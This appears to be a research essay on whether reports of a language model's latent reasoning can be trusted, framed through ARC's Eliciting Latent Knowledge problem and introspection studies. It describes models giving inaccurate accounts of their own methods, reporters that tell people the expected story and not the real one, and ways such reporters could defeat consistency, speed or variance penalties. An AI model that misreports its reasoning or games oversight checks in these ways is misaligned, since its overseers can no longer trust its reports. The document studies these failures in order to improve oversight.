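Chalmers proposes that researchers aim for "thought logging", a system that lists an AI's judgements, goals and similar states as they occur. His extension, "reason logging", would also link an earlier state to a later one whenever the first plays a substantial role in forming the second. A report of latent reasoning is a kind of reason log. For the report to be true, its entries have to meet something like the representational standard, and its links have to meet something like the causal standard. A report can therefore list the right states but be wrong about which ones helped form others.

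To see how the standards diverge, suppose that the reasoner from the multiplication example has some leftovers from training. When it multiplies 48 by 25, its latent thoughts contain 1000 and 200 as well as 12, but the answer depends only on the 12. Here are three reports about it:

| Report | Causal | Representational | Translational |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It added 1000 and 200" | False | Both numbers are there | False |
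| "It divided 48 by 4" | True | 48 and 12 are there, but nothing stands for the division | True |
| "The third latent thought moved along direction u, which produced 1200" | True | True | False, because it uses no human concept of a step |

The first report would convince anyone who only decoded the states. The second describes an operation that the reasoner can carry out without representing it. Someone could test the second report by replacing 48 with 52 in the states and checking whether 12 becomes 13. The third report is correct but gives almost no useful information.

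The causal standard seems the most important of the three for oversight, since people want to know what produced the answer. But a causal report still has to be in terms people understand, so it also requires translation.

### Unused thoughts and several thoughts at once

On logic puzzles, Coconut usually gives the same answer without its latent thoughts. If a reporter decoded a path through the puzzle from those thoughts, its report could be true about what the thoughts contain but false about how Coconut reached its answer. A true account of how Coconut reached its answer would have to mention that the latent thoughts made no difference.

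The causal standard is harder to apply when the reasoner has a backup route. Suppose the reasoner computes 48 × 25 by dividing 48 by 4 and multiplying the resulting 12 by 100, but would split 48 into tens and units if the 12 were deleted. Replacing the 12 with 13 changes the answer to 1300, which shows that the reasoner used the 12, but deleting it leaves the answer at 1200, which wrongly suggests that the reasoner didn't. Philosophers call this preemption, where one cause produces an effect that another would have produced in its absence. A causal report therefore needs to specify which change to the intermediate step it is about.

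A vector can also hold several candidate steps at once. The evidence that Coconut's latent thoughts do this in a breadth-first search is weak, but the possibility matters for any report. Imagine a graph puzzle in which the solver can go to node A or node B, and a latent thought

- h = 0.6a + 0.4b

where a and b are the vectors for those two moves. "It went to A" passes the representational standard, because a decoder can find a in h. But "It went to B" passes as well.

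We can find both moves without knowing what the model is doing with them. Chalmers similarly points out that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active both in a system that represents "Kill humans" and in one that represents "Don't kill humans". Even a complete proposition could be a goal, a belief or a supposition. In the puzzle, h might mean that both nodes are reachable, that one of them is on the right path, or that A is the next move and B is a rejected alternative.

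The weights in a vector, such as 0.6 and 0.4, are probabilities only if the rest of the model uses them as probabilities. They would then be like an entry in Chalmers's sample log for a chess program, which records a confidence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win. Researchers could test whether the model uses the weights this way by raising the weight on b and seeing whether the model becomes more likely to continue from B.

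Some reports about h would still be definitely wrong. If removing b changes what the model does next, "It considered only A" is false. But "It considered B but didn't take it seriously" may have no definite truth value, in which case it can't count as a failure under ARC's test.

### Steps that have no human name

A step may also correspond to nothing that people have a word for, which is a case of ontology mismatch. Christiano and colleagues imagine developers searching for the change to the human's Bayes net that would best predict the video. In the worst case, the best net no longer contains familiar nodes such as "diamond" and "robber". People using it could predict what the camera will show but would have no obvious way to say whether the diamond was still there.

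The mismatch could be physical, with people thinking in solid objects and fluids while an AI thinks in atoms. Christiano and colleagues find this example useful but don't think such a deep physical mismatch is very likely. An AI might also think at a higher level than people do, forecasting events from principles about memes and sociology without reference to what any individual believes or wants. They worry most about messy mismatches, where the AI's concepts are neither finer nor coarser than ours and may not even look like concepts. They think existing language models might already be partly like this, since researchers recognise some of the structures inside them but not many others. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, likewise allows that words may not fully express the states that carry a model's reasoning.

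A report can be right even when the AI's concepts don't match the human's. In one of ARC's examples, an AI knows that viruses cause flu, while its overseers blame miasma, or bad air. If ten people fall ill after a party, and the overseers explain such clusters by miasma, the AI should ideally answer that miasma was present, because something real is producing the pattern that the word refers to. If a terrorist has poisoned all ten guests, the answer should be no, even though the overseers would see the same pattern. Christiano and colleagues treat this as a borderline case that ELK doesn't have to solve, but it suggests that a human term fits if something in the machine plays the role that the term describes.

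A model that reports "I carried the 1" is describing the school method of addition, in which the sum of the units determines whether the tens go up by one. A network might do this with vectors that look nothing like written digits, and "carried" would still be a fair translation. In Anthropic's account of how Claude adds 36 and 59, nothing seems to function as a carried 1, so the report is wrong in that case.

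Chalmers suggests that a thought log may need new notation for propositions that our language can't express. Kantamneni and Tegmark did something like this when they described numbers in language models as points on a helix, a description that means a good deal to a mathematician but little to most people. ARC asks for less. In its example, someone secretly replaces a chair with an identical one. The reporter may say that something beyond the listener's understanding took place, without explaining how, but it must not claim that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it. By the same standard, a reporter may say "I used a method you have no words for", but it must not describe the school method instead.

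### Can any story be made to fit?

A more basic objection is that a sufficiently flexible interpretation can make almost any report count as true. The representational standard is especially vulnerable because a decoder can compute values that the latent thoughts don't contain. If the latent thoughts for 48 × 25 contain only 48 and 12, a decoder can still output 1000 and 200 by splitting 48 into 40 and 8 and multiplying each by 25. If the standard allows any decoder, a report of 1000 and 200 would count as true even though the decoder computed those values itself.

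The causal standard looks safer, because it requires the network's answer to change. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show that it has the same weakness. They study causal abstraction, a formal account of what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. Researchers choose an alignment map φ, an invertible function that rearranges a layer's hidden state h into new coordinates, and assign some of these to each variable in the algorithm. They then test a variable V as follows:

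1. Run the network on two inputs, giving hidden states h and h₂.
2. Compute φ(h) and φ(h₂), and copy the coordinates for V from the second into the first.
3. Apply φ⁻¹ to get an altered hidden state, and let the network finish from there.
4. Make the same swap in the algorithm, and check whether the two answers agree.

The share of cases in which they agree is the interchange-intervention accuracy. Sutter and colleagues prove that, without limits on φ, any network can be mapped perfectly onto any algorithm that gives the same outputs. They assume, among other things, that different inputs produce different hidden states and that the later layers can produce every possible output. Roughly, a hidden state that identifies its input contains everything needed to run any algorithm on that input, so φ itself can run the algorithm.

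They also found such maps in practice. On a task where a model has to work out who receives something in a sentence ("Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to ..."), their maps reached 100% accuracy on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. So for the reasoner that multiplies by 25, an unrestricted map could seem to confirm both division and splitting, since both give the right answer for every number.

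The usual reply is to restrict the map, most often to linear functions, which can't do much computing of their own. Sutter and colleagues agree that their result doesn't hold for linear maps. But researchers who use only linear maps may miss anything the network encodes non-linearly, and Sutter and colleagues see strong evidence that networks encode some concepts this way. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that small recurrent networks do so, but reports no known pretrained large language model in which a non-linear representation realises a causal variable. If none has been found since, linear maps may be good enough for now, though nobody has shown this for latent thoughts.

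Linear maps can mislead too. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that some link causally unrelated features into something that imitates the variable researchers were looking for. More flexible maps make such errors more likely. In one example, the map found a spurious route by which the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural.

Another reply is to demand more of an interpretation than a good fit. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements for treating an internal state as a belief, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree. They adapt easily to reports of reasoning:

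- Accuracy: the decoder is right on problems where developers have good reason to know the steps.
- Coherence: rewording the problem doesn't change the report, and different reports don't contradict each other.
- Uniformity: the same decoder works on different subjects, without anyone adjusting it for each one.
- Use: the model relies on the decoded content to produce its answer.

Herrmann and Levinstein argue that accuracy alone isn't enough, because many other properties coincide with truth in any dataset that people can label. In earlier work, they examined probes that seemed to detect whether a model believed a statement. The probes' accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once the data included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Coherence isn't enough either, since "most Westerners believe this" can be about as coherent as "this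 is true".

Reports of reasoning have a similar problem, because what the reasoner did is often also what a textbook would do. A decoder that solves the task again by itself could be accurate on the known cases, coherent and uniform across subjects. Only the requirement of use would rule it out, and Sutter and colleagues have shown that a flexible enough map can appear to meet that requirement too. Tests of use must therefore be combined with a limit on how much the decoder can compute.

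The objection has no complete answer yet, because it is unclear how strict the limit should be. Sutter and colleagues say there is no principled way to trade a map's simplicity against its accuracy. Christiano and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They expect researchers to choose between interpretations by checking them for consistency and judging which is least likely to describe structure that isn't there. They write that if anyone could define those checks fully, the definition would be a plausible solution to ELK.

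The choice of limit on decoder complexity matters less when the task is to choose between two particular reports. If a linear decoder finds the 12, and replacing it with 13 gives 1300, while finding 1000 and 200 takes a decoder powerful enough to multiply, then division is the better-supported account under any sensible limit. Sutter and colleagues found that language models need simpler maps as training progresses, which suggests that simplicity reflects something about what a network has learned.

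Mistakes can also separate the two accounts. Suppose the reasoner answers 1200 when asked for 50 × 25. Correct splitting gives 1250, so the splitting account no longer matches the network's outputs, and the proof no longer applies to it. Someone could add an exception for 50, but only after seeing the mistake. The division account makes the mistake unsurprising, because 50 doesn't divide evenly by 4. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* argues that the choice of permitted maps should depend on what we want from an explanation. For oversight, that favours accounts that predict a model's mistakes.

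### Questions with definite answers

Friedl and colleagues limit ELK to questions about the value of a variable, and "How did you get that answer?" doesn't name one. Narrower questions avoid most of the difficulties about the right level of description:

| Question | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| Did the answer depend on the latent thoughts? | Replace them with those from another problem and see whether the answer changes |
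| Did the reasoner multiply 12 by 100? | Replace 12 with 13 and look for 1300 |
| Did the reasoner keep B open as well as A? | Remove b from the latent thought and see whether later steps change |
| Did the patch depend on which invoice the test used? | Change the invoice number in the test and compare the patches |

These questions have definite answers only if the person asking specifies the experiment, including what replaces the original latent thoughts. Answering the second and third also requires first finding the representations to change, with a decoder too simple to have produced them itself.

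The question "Did you use the method I would expect?" can also have a definite answer if the person asking specifies the expected method and the intermediate values it needs. A reporter can truthfully answer "no" without being able to describe what the reasoner did instead. In the invoice case, the company has enough reason to reject the patch once it learns that the patch depended on the invoice number. It doesn't need a full translation of the latent thoughts behind several hundred lines of code.

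## Whether a model knows the reasoning it carries out

The SmartVault's predictor can't forecast the video without representing the tampering, but a reasoner can turn 48 into 12 without keeping any record that it divided. This suggests an argument against relying on a model's own account of its reasoning:

1. ELK presupposes that the model has the knowledge people want to elicit.
2. A model can perform a computation without knowing that it performs it.
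3. A model's report on its own reasoning may therefore have no knowledge to draw on.

Whether a model knows the reasoning it carries out depends largely on what counts as knowledge. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) distinguish first-order representations, which a model uses to do a task, from second-order ones, which represent something about the first kind. The 12 is first-order, while "I got 12 by dividing" would be second-order. Singh and colleagues compare the distinction to reflection in programming. Any program uses values in memory, but a reflective program can also get descriptions of those values and act on them.

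A system can carry out a computation without knowing that it is doing so. A pocket calculator, for example, divides but has no representation of itself dividing. It is still an open question how often this is true of language models.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The best-known case of a model computing an answer one way and describing another comes from Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers traced how the model adds 36 and 59 through its features, which are patterns of activation that correspond to something recognisable. They found an approximate path and an exact one. On the approximate path, features for "near 36" and "near 60" lead to one for "the sum is near 92". On the exact path, "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate an entry in a memorised addition table, which leads to "ends in 5". Together, the two results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

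The researchers found the same features active in the conversation where Claude claimed to have carried the 1, so the person's question hadn't made it switch to the school method.

The table entry is also active when nobody has asked for a sum. In one citation, to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, Claude had to predict the year. The volume number ends in 6 and the year before the journal's founding, 1959, ends in 9, so the year of publication ends in 5. Replacing the entry with the one for two numbers ending in 9 changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998. The entry therefore affects the prediction in a setting where an explanation about carrying the one would make no sense.

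Other models add in ways even further from the school method. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, describes an addition module that represents numbers as positions on circles. To add 6 and 8, it separately computes the sum modulo 2, modulo 5, modulo 10 and so on, getting 0, 4 and 4 for those three. Each result only has to be at the right point on its circle, so the procedure doesn't require the model to represent that it is working modulo 5.

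These cases support the claim that models can compute something without knowing how they do it. But a wrong explanation is weak evidence about what Claude knows, because Claude could represent its method in a way that doesn't influence what it writes. To find out, researchers need to test whether models can report any of their internal states.

### Planting a thought and asking about it

The researchers had to work out how Claude adds before they could judge its explanation. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, avoided this by putting a known concept into the model's states. The prompt tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" and will do so on some trials. On those trials, the researcher adds a vector representing a concept to the model's activations. The model is then asked to say whether it detects anything and, if so, what.

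According to an online summary of the paper, the strongest model both noticed the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. The model rarely claimed to detect an injection when there was none. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 generally did best, though Lindsey cautions that the trend across models is complicated and depends on how developers trained them after the initial training on text.

Several groups repeated the experiment on open models. Macar and colleagues (2026) found modest detection rates and no false positives across different prompts and dialogue formats. The ability was absent in base models, which have had only the initial training, and strongest when the model was in its usual assistant role. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) also replicated the detection result in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, but their models could often detect that something was wrong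 without reliably identifying the concept. A model like this might detect an unusual step in its reasoning and invent a description of it.

Singh and colleagues doubt that even detecting an injection shows awareness of internal states. In Lindsey's design, "someone altered my activations" and "something here is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues added a condition that left the activations unchanged but used a prompt telling the model that it was obsessed with some concept and related everything to it. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern on the original task, but often reported an injection in the new condition too. When the models could also choose "the prompt was manipulated", Llama was close to chance and usually chose injection, while Qwen tended to answer that nothing had happened.

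This is a fair objection to the word "introspection", but it matters less for oversight, where a report of a model's states needs to be accurate, however it was produced. Singh and colleagues don't conclude that models can't introspect. The bigger limitation is that an injected concept isn't a step of reasoning. A correct report of the thought "lightning" shows that some contents of a model's states can appear in its output, but not that the model can report how it used them.

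In other experiments, models did well at predicting labels that researchers had computed from the models' own hidden states, but they could have done this without self-knowledge, by reading the text as a human simulator would. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers with access only to the input did as well or better. When they shuffled the labels before defining the direction to predict, so that the direction no longer matched the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell nearly to that of always choosing the most common label.

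### Do models explain themselves better than others can?

A model has privileged access if it can use information about its internal states that an outside observer lacks. The usual test is to train two models on the same labelled facts about one of them. If the model learning about itself does better, it may be using information the other lacks. Solving the problem again would give it no such advantage, since another model of similar ability could do that just as well.

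Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, ran this test using experiments on the model as the source of labels. In one task, the model completes "Paris is the capital of", and the researchers replace some of its hidden states with states from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer receives the inserted state and must predict whether the answer changes and what it changes to. In another task, the model answers a multiple-choice question that ends with a hint such as "Hint: A", and the explainer has to predict what happens to the answer if someone removes the hint. These are the shares of exactly correct explanations when the model under study was Qwen3-8B:

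| Explainer | Replacing a state | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The trained Qwen model has a clear advantage in explaining itself. These labels are much better than reference traces because they record what changed the model's answer. Without training (bottom row), Qwen could report almost none of this, and on the hint task it predicted a change only 8.6% of the time.

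But the advantage may have little to do with self-knowledge. In a further task, explainers described what kinds of text activate particular features of Llama-3.1-8B. An earlier model from the same family, Llama-3-8B, did as well as the model itself (77.0 against 76.2 out of 100). A much larger Llama model scored 63.9, or 74.1 after the researchers trained a map between its states and those of Llama-3.1-8B. Li, Guo and colleagues suggest that an explainer does better when its activations are similar to those of the model it explains, which would let a closely related model read them too.

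Shared format doesn't explain the hint task so easily, because there the explainer receives only text. But Qwen might work out what it would answer without the hint by rerunning much the same computation. Singh and colleagues make this point about an earlier study, in which models predicted their own behaviour better than other models could. A model that predicts itself this way has privileged access, because nothing else can run its computation as well, but it doesn't need a representation of how the computation works.

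The other evidence is mixed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour and each other's. For each model, the other's predictions were as accurate as its own. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which models predicted their own sampling temperature (a setting for how random their output is) no better than they predicted other models'. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers help others predict its behaviour more than explanations from different models do, even when those models are stronger.

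None of these results shows that a model can report its steps. Someone who believed Claude's explanation that it carried the 1 would correctly predict its answer of 95, and its answers to most other sums. An explanation can therefore be very useful for predicting behaviour even if it describes the method incorrectly.

### Which intermediate results can reach a model's words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked directly for the parts of a model's states that it is in a position to talk about. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change to a hidden state affects what the model says at that point or later. For each layer ℓ, they compute:

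- Jₗ = the average of ∂h_final / ∂hₗ over many positions and 1,000 prompts
- lens(hₗ) = softmax(W · norm(Jₗhₗ))

Here h_final is the hidden state at the last layer, norm is the model's usual rescaling, and W is the matrix that turns a state into scores for tokens. Without Jₗ, the formula is the same as the word-scoring probe that Hao and colleagues used on Coconut, except for the rescaling. The averaging is meant to pick out concepts the model could put into words in many contexts, not just those it is about to say.

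In one test, Claude completed the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the lens, though not in the prompt or the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with an unspoken intermediate step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

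The results for arithmetic are similar. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens on Opus 4.5 shows 21, then 42, then 49 at successively deeper layers, and separate experiments confirmed that those depths matter for the calculation. This is encouraging for getting reports of intermediate values. But swapping number words worked poorly in a different set of tests. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may handle small numbers outside this part of its states, or that the lens may not find the representations it uses.

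They also split the vectors for various concepts into a part that the lens can express and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance. When the model had to name something it was thinking of, swapping the lens part for that of another concept put the new concept among its top five answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. Most of what a state contains about a concept therefore seems unavailable for the model to report directly.

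The most relevant experiment for premise 2 used passages with lines of roughly equal length. When Claude continued such a passage, it broke its lines in about the right place, but no character count appeared in the lens. Swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not change where it broke the line. When asked for the length of a line, Claude answered "46", and counts appeared in the lens. The same swap then changed the answer to "65". This pattern held across eleven passages.

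Claude can use information about line length without having it in a reportable form, and can produce it in that form on request. Gurnee and colleagues describe the request as pulling the information into the reportable part of the states. But Claude might instead be counting again because someone asked, in which case the answer would be correct about the line without being a report of what determined the line break. Asking a reasoner about its steps after it has finished carries the same risk. The question may start a new computation, and even if the result is correct, the original reasoning may not have used it.

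These tests also concern the contents of a model's states more than its operations. The model inferred "spider", and the lens shows that it could say the word, but not whether it could report that it had inferred it, or from what.

### The missing test on latent reasoning

All these experiments used ordinary language models, and there seems to be no published test of whether a model like Coconut or CODI can introspect on its latent thoughts. Zhao and colleagues come close with a model that describes its own latent thoughts, but it learned to do so from written solutions. Dilgren and Wiegreffe read such thoughts from outside the model, and their success with arithmetic doesn't show that the models could have reported the same numbers.

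Another study from outside suggests that models may not carry out some of the steps they could be asked to report. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) trained small transformers with CODI's method on tasks where each value depends on the one before. The models often settled on a "late-bottleneck" strategy instead of computing every intermediate value. This can work partly because several earlier values sometimes lead to the same later one. For instance, multiplying 1, 4, 7 or 10 by 4 modulo 12 gives 4. A model that needs only the result doesn't have to keep the number that produced it. If the model also never computed that number, a report that listed it as a step would be false.

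A direct test could combine the methods above. Researchers could replace one latent thought with another whose effect on the answer they had already measured, then ask the reasoner what it had computed. They could also train a second model on the same examples, without access to the latent thoughts, to measure how well the computation can be guessed from the question alone.

### Reading the states without self-knowledge

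A good reply to the argument at the start of this section is that ELK doesn't need the model to know anything about itself. Christiano and colleagues want the predictor's information about the diamond, whether or not the predictor represents the fact that it has this information. Similarly, a reporter that reads the reasoner's states needs those states to contain information about the steps, but the reasoner doesn't need to be aware of the steps. A doctor can likewise use an X-ray to find a fracture that the patient couldn't have described.

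The argument therefore uses "knowledge" in two senses. Premise 1 is true if "knowledge" means information in the states, while premise 2 is about second-order knowledge. The conclusion follows only for reports that depend on second-order knowledge. Reports from a separately trained decoder don't depend on it, and neither do reports from a reasoner that has learned to take its own latent thoughts as input and decode them.

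A model's states may not contain enough information to identify its reasoning. If a decoder finds 48 followed by 12, the reasoner could have divided by 4 or subtracted 36. If another problem started from 52, division would give 13 and subtraction 16, so comparing several problems would settle it. The operation is in the reasoner's weights, which are the same for every problem, while the states of a single run may contain only the operation's inputs and results. A reporter therefore has to learn the operation from many runs or from experiments like those of Li, Guo and colleagues. Llama predicted the effect of replacing Qwen's states exactly right 54.1% of the time in those experiments, so one model can evidently learn something about what another's states do.

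Once a reporter has learned the operation, it can detect from the states when the reasoner departs from its usual practice. For example, if the reasoner mistakes 50 for a multiple of 4, a reporter that finds a 12 in the states can report that the reasoner divided, even if nothing in the reasoner represents this as a division or a mistake.

### Three ways to end up with the expected story

Suppose a reasoner has computed 48 × 25 by dividing, and then reports that it added 1000 and 200. The same false report can have three different causes:

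| Failure | What the reasoner has | Why it gives the wrong account |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing known | 48 and 12, but no record of how it got from one to the other | It has nothing to report and fills the gap with a standard solution |
| Known but not reportable | A representation of the division that can't influence its words | The part that produces the report can't use the representation |
| Reportable but replaced | A representation of the division that it could put into words | Training taught it to give the account that people expect |

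The failure ARC originally described occurs only when a reporter could report a fact but says something else instead, as the human simulator does with the stolen diamond. If nothing in the reasoner records the division, and nobody can infer it from the states, then there is no direct translator for training to find. If the information exists but can't reach the reasoner's words, the problem lies in the choice of reporter. A separate decoder might be able to read the information, but the ELK problem would then apply to the decoder, because training could still lead it to give the expected account.

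Claude's explanation of 36 + 59 probably belongs in one of the first two rows, but we can't tell which from the evidence. Claude has features such as "the sum is near 92" that a decoder could report, but nobody has shown that Claude could report them itself. The line-length count is a clearer example of information that a model uses but doesn't have ready to report, at least until somebody asks for it.

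Training the reasoner on correct labels and checking whether its reports improve on new cases may not tell the failures apart, because training can create an ability that wasn't there before. Singh and colleagues avoided models trained for the injection task for this reason. Qwen's rise from 5.0% to 64.0% could mean that it had known the effects of replacing its states all along and only learned to report them, or that it learned the effects in training. It would be more convincing to find a representation of the division before any such training, and then show that changing it changes the report.

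A reasoner that has no record of the division and no way to infer it should reply that it doesn't know how it got 1200. The labels for a reporter trained on reference traces never include that reply.

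## Training methods meant to favour translation

A direct translator and a shortcut reporter can give identical answers in training, so developers who want the translator have to select for something besides the answers. Christiano and colleagues try adding a penalty, called a regulariser, for some feature of how the reporter computes its answers:

- Training loss = answer loss + λ × penalty

Here λ sets the weight of the penalty. With correct labels, both reporters have an answer loss of zero, so training should settle on whichever has the lower penalty. Theorem 5.2 of Friedl and colleagues wouldn't apply to a penalty that is always higher for the shortcut. Christiano and colleagues consider five penalties and find a counterexample to each. These counterexamples only have to be possible, and some are much more likely than others when the reporter describes reasoning.

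### Simpler or faster reporters

A penalty on the reporter's complexity, such as one that keeps its weights small, is meant to favour the translator because the translator needs only a rule for finding each human concept in the predictor. The human simulator needs a complete model of how people understand the world to work out what a person would conclude from the footage. The penalty may fail when the predictor is complex, because the translator's complexity grows with the predictor's, while the simulator's depends only on its model of people. If the predictor tracks individual atoms, the rule for counting the people in a room could be more complicated than that entire model.

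Small latent reasoners don't seem to pose that difficulty, at least in arithmetic, where Dilgren and Wiegreffe could often decode the intermediate results. However, the shortcut is also much easier to learn here, because developers usually build a reporter from a language model that has already learned how people write out solutions. Such a reporter can give the textbook account with almost no change to its weights, but to translate, it would still have to learn to read vectors that appear in no text. A penalty on weight changes could therefore favour the shortcut even when the reasoner is small, which makes ARC's counterexample stronger.

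A penalty on computation time is meant to favour the translator, which can look up what the predictor has already inferred, while the simulator has to carry out the inference again in human terms. ARC's counterexample is that this repeated inference may take little computation on the training cases. Cases hard enough to slow the simulator down, such as those that involve breaking a code, might be too hard for the translator as well. Christiano and colleagues consider this penalty more promising than one on complexity, because some clever dataset might still give the translator a lasting advantage.

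Reasoning seems a good source for such a dataset, because some problems are slow to solve but easy to set. Developers can multiply 101 by 103 and ask a reasoner to factor the result, 10,403. Suppose the reasoner notices that this is 102² − 1², which equals (102 − 1)(102 + 1). A re-solver that uses the school method has to try 25 primes that fail before it reaches 101, so a strict time limit might rule it out. The limit wouldn't rule out an answer reader, which could find 101 in the reasoner's states and write that the reasoner tried each prime in turn until 101 worked. Checking the arithmetic wouldn't expose this false account, because the smaller primes do all fail. ARC's counterexample is therefore weaker for re-solvers here, but the penalty does very little to prevent reporters that start from the answer.

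### Reliance on late variables

Christiano and colleagues also suggest penalizing the reporter for all the computation needed to produce whatever it reads. The human simulator needs the predicted video, which the predictor computes last. The translator can read an earlier stage, once the predictor has inferred that a robber took the diamond. In latent reasoning, the final answer corresponds to the video, so a reporter that reads only the final answer is suspect. A translator asked about 48 × 25 needs the 48 and the 12, which both exist before the reasoner computes 1200.

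A reporter could avoid the penalty by reading only the earliest variables and recomputing the rest, so ARC also penalises the reporter's computation. Its counterexample is a very competent robber who tampers with the camera first and takes the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. Once he has tampered with the camera, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether he will steal it is still undecided. A reporter that stops there to save time will answer that the diamond is safe.

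In the SmartVault, this happens only with an unusual robber, but in reasoning it is the normal case. From the question alone, people expect the reasoner to work out 48 × 25 by tens and units. A re-solver that reads the question and does a line or two of working could easily incur a smaller penalty than the translator.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) held a competition for further ideas in early 2022 and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* groups most of them into families and gives a counterexample to each. In one variant of the late-variables idea, developers train a second model to predict the camera footage from only the activations that the reporter reads, and penalise the reporter if the second model succeeds. This would work badly for reasoning because the steps of a calculation reveal its result, whereas the true location of the diamond doesn't reveal what a hacked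 camera shows. If the second model has the 12 and has learned the method, it can compute 1200, so the translator would be penalised for reading the right step.

### Working with many different models

A translator is specific to one predictor. It might learn, for example, that there is a diamond in the room whenever the predictor's 38th and 187th nodes are equal, and it would produce gibberish if someone rearranged the nodes. The human simulator needs only the video, so it works with any predictor that represents video in the same way. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider a penalty that grows with the number of predictors for which a reporter gives plausible answers.

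For latent reasoning, developers could train ten reasoners from different random starting weights, then give the reporter for one of them the latent thoughts of the other nine. A re-solver can see the question, so it would write a sensible solution every time, which would reveal that it was not translating. ARC's counterexample is a reporter that first checks whether it has the usual predictor. If so, it acts as a human simulator, and otherwise it answers with nonsense. This check is easy to add when the predictor is simple to describe. It might be even easier with half a dozen latent thoughts, if a small classifier could recognise their usual pattern, so the counterexample seems at least as strong for latent reasoning.

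But nothing pushes a reporter to learn this check unless developers train it against the penalty. The ten reasoners may be more useful as a test after training than as part of it. They would have to be properly independent, because a good reporter may also work on a model closely related to its own, as one of Bersia and Gaintseva's oracles did.

### Inconsistency across inputs

A human simulator treats each case separately, so its answers may be inconsistent across similar cases. For example, two runs of the SmartVault might be nearly identical, except that a person could spot the tampering in only one of them. A reporter that describes tampering only in that run may be describing what people can see. ARC proposes penalising such patterns, and its counterexample is a reporter that learns to produce whatever set of stories passes the consistency checks. Christiano and colleagues admit that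 their argument for this counterexample is far from conclusive, since keeping many stories consistent could take more work than translating.

When reports describe reasoning, a false account may need no extra work to be consistent. The textbook account of multiplying by 25 is perfectly consistent because the reasoner always splits the number into tens and units. The true account looks irregular because the reasoner splits 47, divides 48 and splits 49. People who judged the reports by how well they fit together might therefore penalise the translator. This makes the counterexample much stronger for reasoning, unless the checks also cover the reasoner's behaviour, such as its wrong answer of 1200 for 50 × 25, which only the division explains.

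Abram Demski won a prize for a proposal that uses more of the model's behaviour. Developers make the smallest change to the predictor's state that changes the reporter's answer to one question, let the predictor recompute everything that depends on it, and check whether the reporter's other answers still make sense. The Alignment Research Center replies that a bad reporter could treat one part of the state as a signal. The smallest change would then be to write a message there, and the reporter would give other answers consistent with that message.

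This trick is harder when the reasoner prints an answer. Suppose developers alter the latent thoughts until the report changes from "12 × 100" to "13 × 100", then let the reasoner finish. If the change affected only a private signal, the reasoner would still print 1200, not 1300. But an answer reader can pass this test whenever the latent thoughts already contain the answer. To change its report from "1000 + 200" to "1000 + 300", developers would have to change 1200 to 1300 in the latent thoughts, and the reasoner might well print 1300.

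In another family of proposals, developers train a series of predictors, each slightly more complex than the last, and adapt the reporter a little each time. They hope that the first reporter will be a translator and that continuing to translate will always be easier than switching to another way of answering. This approach suits latent reasoning unusually well because Coconut's training already produces such a series, stage by stage. At the start, the steps are still written out, so a reporter could simply copy them. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that at some point adopts a quite different way of predicting, which makes the old translation useless. Something like this may happen in Coconut on ProsQA, where models became much less responsive to changes in the correct path when training removed their last written step.

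### Reports that vary with the model's state

Several entrants in ARC's competition suggested rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's state, because the human simulator gives the same answer whenever the footage is the same. ARC's counterexample is a reporter that works out which stories people would find plausible, then uses some irrelevant detail of the state as a random seed to choose between them.

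Suppose people would accept two accounts of 48 × 25. One splits the 48 into 40 and 8, which gives 1000 + 200. The other rounds it up to 50 and subtracts, which gives 1250 − 50. The reasoner uses neither, because it divides by 4. A bad reporter describes the split whenever the tenth number in a certain hidden state is positive and the subtraction whenever it is negative. That number has nothing to do with the method, but it changes with the wording of the question:

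| Question | Tenth number | Direct translator | Random-seed reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 × 25 | 0.31 | 12 × 100 | 1000 + 200 |
| 25 × 48 | −0.12 | 12 × 100 | 1250 − 50 |
| What is 48 times 25? | 0.08 | 12 × 100 | 1000 + 200 |
| Multiply 48 by 25 | −0.27 | 12 × 100 | 1250 − 50 |

The random-seed reporter varies more, so it gets the larger reward. It can still give the expected account on the labelled cases and keep its perfect score. The counterexample is stronger for reasoning than for the diamond because it depends on people being unsure what happened, and they are almost always unsure which valid solution a model used.

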